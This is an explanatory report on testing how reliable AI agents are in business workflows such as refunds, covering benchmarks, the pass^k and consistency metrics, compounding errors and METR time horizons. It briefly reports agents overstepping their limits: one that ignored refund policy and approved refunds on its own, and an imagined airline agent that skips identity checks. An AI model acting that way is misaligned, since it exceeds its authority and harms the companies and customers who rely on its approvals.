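# How reliable are AI agents in company workflows, and how can their reliability be tested?

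## What is an AI agent expected to do in a company workflow, and what does "reliable" mean?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools and reading their results. For example, it can look up a customer's order and send a refund, not just explain how refunds work as a chatbot would. Such products are already on the market. The payments news site PYMNTS reported on 1 December 2026, in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds*, that Amazon Web Services had added such agents to its customer service software.

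A workflow is a business process that crosses several steps, systems and people. A refund, for example, involves a customer database, a payment system, a policy document, an approver and a ticket log. Companies design workflows to come out the same way every time. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), a paper on auditing agents before deployment, lists the usual ways of doing this: approval rules, validation checks, procedures for exceptions, and separation of duties, so that whoever requests a payment cannot also approve it. A language model, by contrast, generates its output from probabilities, so the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. Much of the trouble with agents in companies comes from putting a component that varies in this way into a process designed to be consistent.

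### How an agent acts on company systems

A language model without tools only produces text. It can list the steps of a refund, but the user has to open the documents and create the tickets one by one (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An agent carries out such steps itself by running the model in a loop. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes one turn of this loop. The software collects an observation, such as the customer's message or the latest tool result, and retrieves any relevant stored information. The model proposes an action. A checking layer validates the proposal, the software executes it, and the result feeds into the next turn.

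The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that runs this loop, supplies the tools and handles errors. The AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. A company that puts the same model into a different scaffold therefore cannot assume that the original test score still applies.

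The agent uses outside software through tool calls, which are structured requests such as a database query or a refund order. Many companies connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose developers compare it to a USB-C port because one connector works with many devices. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls it the de facto standard in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

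In the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, every tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts (*Tools*, 2026). To issue a refund, for example, the model names the refund tool and fills in an order number and an amount. A server runs the tool and returns a result with an error flag. If the model asks for a tool that does not exist or sends a malformed request, the server returns a protocol error, which a model can seldom repair. If the tool runs into a problem such as an invalid date, the result contains an explanation, and the model can correct the input and try again. Neither mechanism helps when the tool returns a well-formed but false answer.

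### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that her coffee grinder arrived broken and she wants her money back. The list price was $180, and she paid $160 after a voucher. The shop refunds the price paid for damaged goods within 30 days of delivery. Staff must verify a customer's identity before opening an account, and a supervisor must approve any refund above $150.

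The agent first has to establish who is contacting it. It may pick the wrong one of two accounts with similar names, or skip the check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller volunteers a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm is done. But the agent has still broken a rule, and a stranger who guessed a reference could get into the account the same way.

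Next, the agent reads the order record. The delivery date may be missing, or a database update may have changed the date format, so that 3 April now looks like 4 March and the claim appears to be too late. The agent may also read the list price instead of the price paid. The supervisor then approves $180, the payment system pays it, and the ticket log records it, so all the entries agree on the wrong amount.

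When the agent then consults the policy, it may find last year's version, miss an exception on another page, or state a rule that isn't in any document. Rabanser and colleagues recount a case in which Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow refunds after travel. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had written and ordered it to pay damages.

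Since $160 is above the limit, the agent must ask the supervisor and wait. It could fail by paying without asking, or by sending a summary that omits the one fact the supervisor needs. Digital Today reports that Suja Viswesan, an IBM executive, described a failure at this step, though the account is second-hand: a customer service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own.

After getting approval, the agent calls the payment tool, but the call times out and it is unclear whether the money was sent. If it was and the agent tries again, the customer may be paid twice, receiving $320 in total. Engineers guard against this by making the operation idempotent, which means that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. The NSA notes that MCP does not itself enforce idempotency and that the developers responsible for it may overlook it.

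Finally, the agent writes to the customer and closes the ticket. Its message that the refund is on its way is little proof that the refund was processed. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic's sample test for a refund checks that the system shows a processed refund and a resolved ticket, and that the agent called the tools for verifying identity, paying an amount within a limit and sending a confirmation. Both kinds of check are needed because an agent can produce the right records while breaking a rule, or follow every rule but leave the ticket open, which can lead a colleague to pay the same claim again.

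### The same refund as a demonstration

Suppose a vendor shows the agent to the shop's managers. The customer writes, and within a minute the agent finds the order, quotes the policy, gets approval with a click and makes the payment. This is an isolated demonstration, which shows or tests an agent on a chosen task, usually with clean data, working tools and a single run.

Many conditions stay fixed when a vendor demonstrates an agent to managers. The vendor chooses the task, and it doesn't include a request like a refund for half of a gift basket bought with two cards. The customer record is complete and consistent, and the payment tool responds at once. The policy fits on one page and exists in only one version. Someone watches the screen, ready to step in. The agent runs only once, so the managers can't tell whether a second run would end the same way.

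Managers still learn from the demonstration that the agent can process a refund under those conditions, which they need to know first. They learn almost nothing about how it performs when the conditions change, and the change they are probably least likely to notice later is that the observer is gone. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a case in the legal department of a major aerospace company, where an agent built by the department's own staff had begun to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how anyone would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, nobody knew.

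An agent usually goes through two more stages between a demonstration and daily use. One is a benchmark, in which testers give the agent a fixed set of tasks and grade every agent's results by the same method. In customer service benchmarks, a second language model often plays the customer, and the databases are copied or made up. The vendor can no longer choose the task, but the other conditions of a demonstration often remain. Rabanser and colleagues complain that most agent benchmarks report one accuracy figure from one run in an unchanging environment.

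In a pilot, the agent handles the company's own cases under restrictions. The shop might let it draft refunds that employees then carry out, or let it pay only small amounts. Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended this gradual approach in May 2026, starting with lower-risk tasks, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. The last stage is production, where the agent handles whatever cases arrive and its actions change real accounts.

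A benchmark tests whether an agent can do the work, but a company about to deploy one has to determine whether it meets a required level of reliability with acceptable human oversight and at a tolerable cost, in the terms of *READY or Not* (2026).

### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable if it can do a task, and reliable if it does the task correctly every time, under changing conditions, with predictable and limited failures. A single success rate mixes the two. For example, two agents might each get 60% of refunds right. The first always succeeds with ordinary returns but always fails when the customer paid partly by gift card. The second has a 60% chance of success on any request. The shop can use the first agent right away by sending gift-card orders to its staff. It can't write a similar rule for the second, and two customers with identical claims may get opposite answers.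 Rabanser and colleagues note that this inconsistency can damage a company's reputation and perhaps expose it to legal liability.

Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated length of time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why this definition does not transfer directly to agents. It is unclear whether reaching a correct result by an unsafe route counts as a failure, the range of requests is open-ended, and the surrounding software and data keep changing. These obstacles are serious for a general-purpose assistant but smaller for a single workflow, because the shop can write down what counts as a failed refund, draw test cases from last year's tickets and list the systems involved.

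In place of a single probability, Rabanser and colleagues take four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divide them into twelve metrics:

- **Consistency:** the agent treats the same refund request the same way each time.
- **Robustness:** the agent still handles the refund properly when a tool fails, a data format changes or the customer words the request differently.
- **Predictability:** the agent's stated confidence shows which refunds it is likely to get wrong.
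- **Bounded harm:** when the agent does fail, the damage stays small and, if possible, reversible.

Rabanser and colleagues call the last dimension safety, which here concerns only the severity of operational failures. They leave it out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. Aviation regulators similarly set a separate target for catastrophic failures of less than one per billion flight hours.

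Rabanser and colleagues give two reasons to keep distinguishing reliability from capability as models improve. The stronger one is that accuracy always depends on the conditions in which it is measured. An agent that gets every refund right with clean records and working tools may still make mistakes after a database update, and its earlier perfect score would not have revealed that risk. The other reason is that, although a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. That may not remain true for long on a task as narrow as a standard refund.

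### With or without a person in between

How reliable the agent has to be depends on what happens to its output. If a person reviews the work before it takes effect, a bad draft takes a few minutes to correct, but if the agent acts unattended, its output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be, as Rabanser and colleagues put it, "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". At 1,000 refunds a month, a reviewer would have 100 drafts to correct, while without review 100 customers would get the wrong amount of money.

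The first figure holds only if the reviewer catches the errors. In the example above, a supervisor who saw only a neat request for $180 had no reason to object, because the mistake was visible only in the order record. A supervisor who opens every record will find it, but the shop then saves much less work than it hoped. Predictability is valuable in practice because, if the agent's confidence is a good guide to its errors, people can examine the doubtful refunds closely and let the others through.

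The choice doesn't have to cover the whole workflow, either. Xu separates actions by how easily someone can reverse them. Looking up an order is harmless, while a payment may call for extra verification or human confirmation. So the shop could let the agent read records unattended but make it stop before sending money. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but according to its documentation, the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. The NSA reports that some implementations have no way to codify such approvals. If the shop wants a supervisor's approval before every refund above $150, it has to build that stop into the scaffold or the payment system, because a stop written only in the agent's instructions depends on the model following them.

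## If an agent succeeds once, how often will it succeed again?

One successful run is weak evidence that an agent will succeed again. An agent that handles a refund request correctly half the time will look perfect in half of all single tests. To find its success rate, testers have to reset the customer records, send the same request repeatedly and count the correct results. A supervisor who approves payments can stop some wrong refunds, but the shop still needs to know how many to expect.

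### Two measures for repeated runs

Researchers use such counts to calculate two measures. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the probability that all k succeed. Both equal the ordinary success rate when k = 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Programmers, who used pass@k first, need only one success because they can let a model write ten versions of a program, run automatic tests on all ten and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer of an airline or a shop, introduced pass^k for work where one success isn't enough. A customer service agent gets one try per customer, and the next customer with the same problem should get the same answer.

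Suppose testers run a task n times and count c successes. Raising c/n to the power k would overestimate pass^k on average. *τ-bench* avoids this bias by estimating pass^k as the probability that k runs drawn at random from the n recorded runs are all successes. Similarly, it estimates pass@k as the probability that at least one of the k runs is a success.

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

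Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. Say the agent refunds the broken coffee grinder correctly in four of five runs. Five runs form ten pairs, and both runs succeed in six of them, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. A benchmark calculates this for each task and averages the results. It needs at least k runs per task, so it can't estimate pass^10 from five runs without further assumptions.

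An agent's average success rate doesn't determine its pass^k. Suppose two agents both average 80% on 100 tasks. The steady agent solves the same 80 tasks every time and always fails the other 20, so its pass^5 is 80%. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at every task, so its pass^5 is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. Any agent that averages 80% has a pass^5 between these two values. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the customer service test in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the ordinary success rate to separate repeatability from skill. At k = 5, that ratio is 1 for the steady agent and 0.41 for the erratic one.

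The order reverses on pass@5. The steady agent stays at 80%, while the erratic agent reaches 99.97% because it almost never fails the same task five times in a row. A vendor who records five takes of a demonstration and shows the best one is in effect reporting pass@5. An agent that gets a refund right only 40% of the time will produce at least one good take in 92% of such sessions, but five good takes in only 1%. Pass^k is the relevant measure when an agent works unattended, because nobody is there to pick the best take.

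Pass^k only describes repeated attempts at the same task. If the shop sends each agent five different requests at random, both the steady agent and the erratic one have about a one-in-three chance of getting all five right. The steady agent is still more useful, because if staff can tell which tasks it always fails, such as the gift-card orders, they can take those over.

### How the Princeton study measured reliability

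τ-bench tests repetition but not disturbances such as failing tools, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, whose four dimensions of reliability appeared earlier, includes both. It covers fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contributes 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench contributes 26 airline tasks, the ones left after the removal of tasks with grading errors.

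Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real customers, such as "pls" for "please". In separate runs, they made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, or changed field names and date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for broken rules.

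Outcome consistency, one of the twelve metrics, gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the task's runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

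An agent that fails every time also scores 1 on outcome consistency, because its results are perfectly predictable. pass^5 would give the same agent zero. The difference arises because Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that would not simply repeat the accuracy score. Outcome consistency alone is therefore not enough for a buyer to judge an agent.

Two further metrics compare the agent's actions across runs. Suppose the agent looks up the customer, then the purchase, and then pays the refund. In another run, it looks up the purchase before the customer. The mix of actions is identical, so the distributional score is 1. The sequence score is based on how many edits turn one list of actions into the other. Two edits are needed on a list of three, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Either sequence may be correct, but an auditor will find an agent harder to check if its sequence varies.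 Another metric covers variation in cost, time and number of calls.

The robustness metrics are ratios. If an agent solves 80% of tasks in their original wording and 60% when they are paraphrased, its prompt robustness is 60/80, or 0.75. The researchers cap the ratio at 1 and calculate robustness to tool faults and changed data formats the same way.

Predictability concerns the confidence ratings and has two parts. One is calibration, which is how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent is right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. To measure calibration, the researchers group tasks by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group. They then average the gaps, weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every refund and gets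 70% right scores 0.8.

Calibration alone doesn't help the shop decide which refunds to check. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every refund and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the refunds it got right from those it got wrong. Discrimination measures this as the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence (from 0 to 1) and result (0 or 1). The agent that always reports 80% gets 0.84, while an agent with the same success rate that reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures gets 0.98.

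The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, which is weighted from 0.25 for low to 1 for high. The overall reliability score excludes safety and is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

### What the fifteen models did

Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The difference may come from how the tasks are structured, because an airline agent on τ-bench chooses among a few tools with fixed inputs, while a GAIA agent can search the web in many different ways.

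Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to pick the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the computing resources they used varied widely, most of all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's *Key Findings* attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task and so more room to vary. Models that reason at length before acting were generally more reliable than those that don't, but their advantage in reliability was smaller than their advantage in accuracy.

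Most models coped well with the study's mild tool failures and data format changes but, perhaps surprisingly, some did worse when the task was paraphrased. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when the customer wrote carelessly, but several lost a lot on GAIA when the question was reworded, probably because a slightly different reading can start a completely different search.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, with Anthropic's Claude models leading. But on τ-bench, the benchmark closer to company work, Rabanser and colleagues still found severe overconfidence in all agents and only modest improvement in the newer Claude models. For most models, letting agents skip the tasks where their confidence was lowest raised accuracy there no more than skipping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. A shop that planned to let agents handle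 the refunds they were confident about and send the rest to staff would have gained little with most of these models.

Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common was a wrong charge or refund.

### Repeated runs with newer models

The newest models in the Princeton study date from April and May 2026. Two later benchmarks repeat the basic experiment with newer systems and many more tasks.

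*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks from nine areas of business, including retail, travel and payments. The three researchers work at Salesforce, which sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, where companies keep their customer records. Every run starts from fresh records, and a language model plays the customer. A run succeeds only if it passes every check that applies to the task, such as checks for the right tool calls, amounts, order of actions and end state. In one run, the agent's reply, its actions and their order all passed their checks, but it had charged a $15.50 purchase twice. Only the end-state check caught the error, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

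All sixteen systems ran the whole benchmark three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first each time, solving 464, 480 and 480 tasks, an average of 85.5%. Although its last two totals were equal, 30 tasks changed their result between those rounds, fifteen in each direction. Only 434 tasks, or 78.2%, succeeded in all three rounds. It follows from these totals that at least 61 tasks succeeded in some rounds and failed in others.

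| System | Average success | Solved in all three rounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 73.5% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 74.8% | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 75.1% | 0.91 |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 67.3% | 51.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 65.0% | 54.9% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 63.1% | 52.4% | 0.83 |

If Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same chance on every task, like the erratic agent above, it would have solved only 63% of tasks in all three rounds. It actually solved 78%, so it is closer to the steady agent, and most of its failures recur on the same tasks. The ranking also changes a little with the measure. Claude Opus 5 has the second-best average but ranks sixth for tasks solved in all three rounds, though the systems around it are so close that this could be chance.

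Results also differ widely between areas, which an average over all 555 tasks doesn't show. In the first round, the sixteen systems solved an average of 56% of customer support tasks, and each did worse there than on the benchmark as a whole. A company that plans to use an agent for support should look at the support score before the overall one.

No model from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 series was included, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models from both on much simpler material. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that require the same skill. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answer in a single turn without tools, so the results don't directly measure how reliable agents are, but they do show how consistent the underlying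 model is before tools and long conversations add other sources of error.

Eighteen models answered every question six times. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Under the strictest measure, a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly in four runs, for a total of sixteen correct answers. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of families, and the best five models averaged 85.8%. Small differences in accuracy became large under this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single answers and by 29.4 points on families.

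Across the eighteen models, about half of this drop came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and half from questions it failed in only some. By contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra's answers hardly varied. It got 97.8% right in one run and 97.5% right in all of four runs, and nearly all of its failed families were due to a question it got wrong every time. At the other end, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 68.7% in one run to 52.6% in all of four.

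Recurring failures are easier to manage only if someone can predict where they will occur, and Kelly and colleagues' results suggest this is difficult. When one of the twelve best models failed anywhere in a family of four similar questions, it usually had trouble with exactly one and solved the other three in every run. A simple rule like the one for gift-card orders won't catch a request that differs only in a detail of the wording or picture from three that the agent handles correctly.

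Buyers can influence the result through one setting, how much a model reasons before it answers. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 74.3% of families, 18 percentage points fewer than at its highest effort setting. Yet almost every model still had a close to 100% chance of succeeding at least once in a family at low effort. A demonstration could therefore look the same at either setting, even if the cheaper, low-effort one fails far more often in daily use.

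Success rates should be higher on ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misread images, which matters if a request includes a photo of a broken grinder but not if it includes only an order number. People also made mistakes. A single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and nobody measured how people do on sixteen answers in a row.

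### Why the same request can take a different course

A language model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then picks one. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should give the same output. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever it was available, but the runs still differed.

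Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store most decimal numbers only approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two numbers the machine adds first. A provider's servers process requests from many customers in batches, and both the batch size and the scheduling of calculations on the chip change with traffic. The same request may therefore have its numbers added in a slightly different order each time. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference in rounding is sometimes enough to swap them. The agent then continues from a different text, perhaps opens a different record, and the two runs diverge. The shop can't control this, because it depends on what the provider's other customers are doing.

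Runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to rounding. Users can't set the temperature on many reasoning models. Web pages change between runs. In a customer service test, the model that plays the customer may phrase its messages differently, and an agent that gets the order number in the first message has an easier job than one that has to ask for it.

Banerjee and colleagues measured the influence of the simulated customer by running six agents with two models in that role, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Average success differed by at most 2 points between the two simulators, while between 7% and 14% of individual results changed. But between 5% and 10% of results also changed from one round to the next with the same simulator, so most of the changes would probably have occurred without switching simulators.

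In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) examined which parts of a run vary when an agent repeats a task. Six models each carried out 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs, using simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sequence of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, but the inputs to those tools, such as search terms and dates, averaged only 0.69. Input similarity was 0.52 for vague requests, such as asking for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for clear ones. The wording of the request, which a company can improve without buying anything, made more difference in this study than the choice of model.

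Agents that used tools in a more consistent sequence were also correct more often. Yagubyan found that 90% of runs were correct when the similarity between tool sequences was above 0.90, compared with 61% below it. Variation in the tools' inputs had no significant link to correctness, and the paper calls it benign. That conclusion fits tasks where "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact, but it would be dangerous for refunds, where a different input could mean paying a customer $180 instead of $160.

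The same paper recommends watching an agent's first two tool calls, because 60% of the differences between runs began there. But even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average, which left little room for differences to begin later. The tests also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, at a temperature of 1.0, so the exact figures may not carry over to current agents.

### Does enough capability make an agent reliable?

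The Princeton study is best known for its claim that reliability lags behind capability. One objection is that companies could wait for better models, since a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues expect perfect accuracy to stay out of reach because researchers will keep making benchmarks harder as models improve. This answers the objection well for research, but less well for a refund department, whose standard claims don't get harder every year.

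Part of the lag also comes from how reliability is scored. Suppose an old model never solved a certain task and a new one solves it in half of its runs. Outcome consistency for that task falls from its maximum to nearly its minimum, even though the new model is better. Robustness to tool faults was already close to its maximum in most models, so it had little room to rise. An average of such measures will tend to stay flat while accuracy rises.

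pass^k doesn't behave like this, because any increase in a task's success rate raises it. Measured this way, capability and reliability have moved together more closely. In *Humanity's First Exam* the models with the best single answers are, with few exceptions, also the best over sixteen answers, and the leading model hardly varies between runs. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* the systems with high averages also solve more tasks in all three rounds. The objection is therefore right about a good deal: better models have become more repeatable, and on simple questions without tools the best one has nearly closed the gap between one run and four.

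A buyer can't judge an agent's reliability from its accuracy score alone. Nemotron Super 3 120B has a higher average in the table above than Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, but there were 22 fewer tasks that it solved in all three rounds. Even the best system in that table failed at least once on more than a fifth of its tasks.

The Princeton study used 26 tasks on τ-bench, so each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers used one scaffold per benchmark, and a different scaffold might change a model's profile considerably. A language model judged the violations, and the researchers did not measure its errors against human judges. They also ran the agents at temperature zero, which probably made them look more consistent than they are in products that use a higher setting. These limits do not undermine the finding that the same agent often gives different results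 on the same task, which Banerjee and colleagues confirmed on a much larger set. The claim that two years of progress barely improved reliability is less certain, and it depends heavily on how one builds the score.

The more often an agent repeats a task, the closer to perfect it has to be before its consistency stops being a concern. If a shop receives the same standard refund claim 100 times a month and its agent gets each one right 99% of the time, with errors occurring at random, the chance of a month without a wrong refund is 37%. With an agent that is right 99.9% of the time, that chance rises to 90%.

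## Why do success rates fall as steps, systems and other agents are added?

The refund for the broken coffee grinder is a chain of steps, from the identity check to the closed ticket. If every lookup, comparison and message counts as a step, one refund can take 20 steps, and each additional system adds more. An agent that is good at every step can therefore still fail often on the whole refund.

### The compounding formula

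Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and all n steps with probability p^n:

success over n steps = p^n

The calculation is the same as for pass^k, except that the agent takes n different steps instead of repeating one task k times. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 77% of five-step tasks, 36% of 20-step tasks and 8% of 50-step tasks. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 82% of 20-step tasks. To complete 95% of them, it would have to get 99.74% of steps right, or make about one mistake in 390 steps.

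This formula is a useful warning that a step that works 95% of the time can look excellent in a demonstration and still make a long workflow unreliable. It doesn't predict actual success rates well, because real agents break its assumptions in several ways.

### Why real agents depart from the formula

Errors tend to cluster in the same tasks. Suppose each of 20 steps fails in 5% of refunds. If all the failures fall on the same refunds, perhaps because 5% of customers have a corrupted record, the agent completes the other 95% without a mistake. If every failure falls on a different refund, each refund contains one and the agent completes none. The success rate for the whole task can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 95%, and the formula's 36% applies only when failures are independent.

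Steps also differ in difficulty, so a company gains more from finding its weakest step than from knowing the average success rate per step. Suppose a refund takes 20 steps. The agent succeeds 99.9% of the time on 19 of them, but only 70% of the time on the other, reading the price actually paid after a voucher. It then completes 69% of refunds. Perfecting the 19 easy steps would raise that to only 70%, but having a clerk reliably do the hard one would raise it to 98%.

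The value of p can also drop as the task goes on. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, describes tests in which web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% of the same tasks placed inside a longer interaction. The agents mostly failed because they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops, even though the information they needed was still in the text available to the model. Software agents in long conversations similarly reread files and repeated tool calls that had already failed. A constant p taken from short tests would therefore overestimate such agents' reliability on long tasks.

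In the other direction, an agent can notice a mistake and repair it. Let r be the share of mistakes that it repairs. A step then fails for good only if the agent makes a mistake, with probability 1 − p, and doesn't repair it, with probability 1 − r:

success over n steps = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

If an agent gets 95% of steps right and 80% of its errors are corrected, the failure rate per step is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. The chance of completing 20 steps successfully rises from 36% without correction to 82%. Raising it to 95% would require correcting about 95% of errors.

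Repair is therefore as important as accuracy, but r depends heavily on the kind of mistake. It may be close to 1 for an invalid date, because the tool reports the error, and close to 0 for a wrong refund amount, because nothing flags it. An attempted repair can also do damage. For example, an agent that retries a payment after a timeout may pay twice.

### What time horizons show about longer tasks

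The best-known measurements of how success falls with task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first times skilled people on software tasks. Agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives an agent's chance of success for each human working time. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is more relevant to a company. The agent itself usually takes much less time than either horizon.

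GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two numbers allow a rough test of the compounding formula. If GPT-5 were equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 44 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was shorter, so GPT-5 failed more often on fairly short tasks than the formula predicts.

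Differences between tasks of the same length probably explain much of this, because length is only a rough guide to difficulty. METR looked at tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, on which GPT-5 succeeded about half the time. GPT-5 solved about a third of them in every run, failed about a third in every run, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin flip, it would have solved only about 2% of the tasks in all six runs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily.

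Horizons have grown quickly, but the estimates have become less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

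METR responded with harder tasks in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

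The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats human working times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

METR's horizons also come from self-contained tasks that software can grade. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which infers a model's horizon from its scores on other benchmarks, but it is hard to attribute a 33-fold difference to that alone.

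METR does not publish a 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent would succeed 99% of the time, though a refund department would want that figure. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes corresponds to a 99% horizon of about two minutes.

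### Failures that no single step contains

Some tasks fail even though the agent gets every step right. Suppose the shop's refund account has a daily limit of $2,000. One agent correctly refunds customers for a recalled kettle all morning and reaches the limit by noon, so the shop can't refund the broken grinder that day. Or the agent offers the customer store credit because that is quickest, and the payment system then blocks a refund to her card for the same order. Or it asks the supervisor for approval on day 29 after delivery, the answer comes on day 31, and the system rejects the claim as late.

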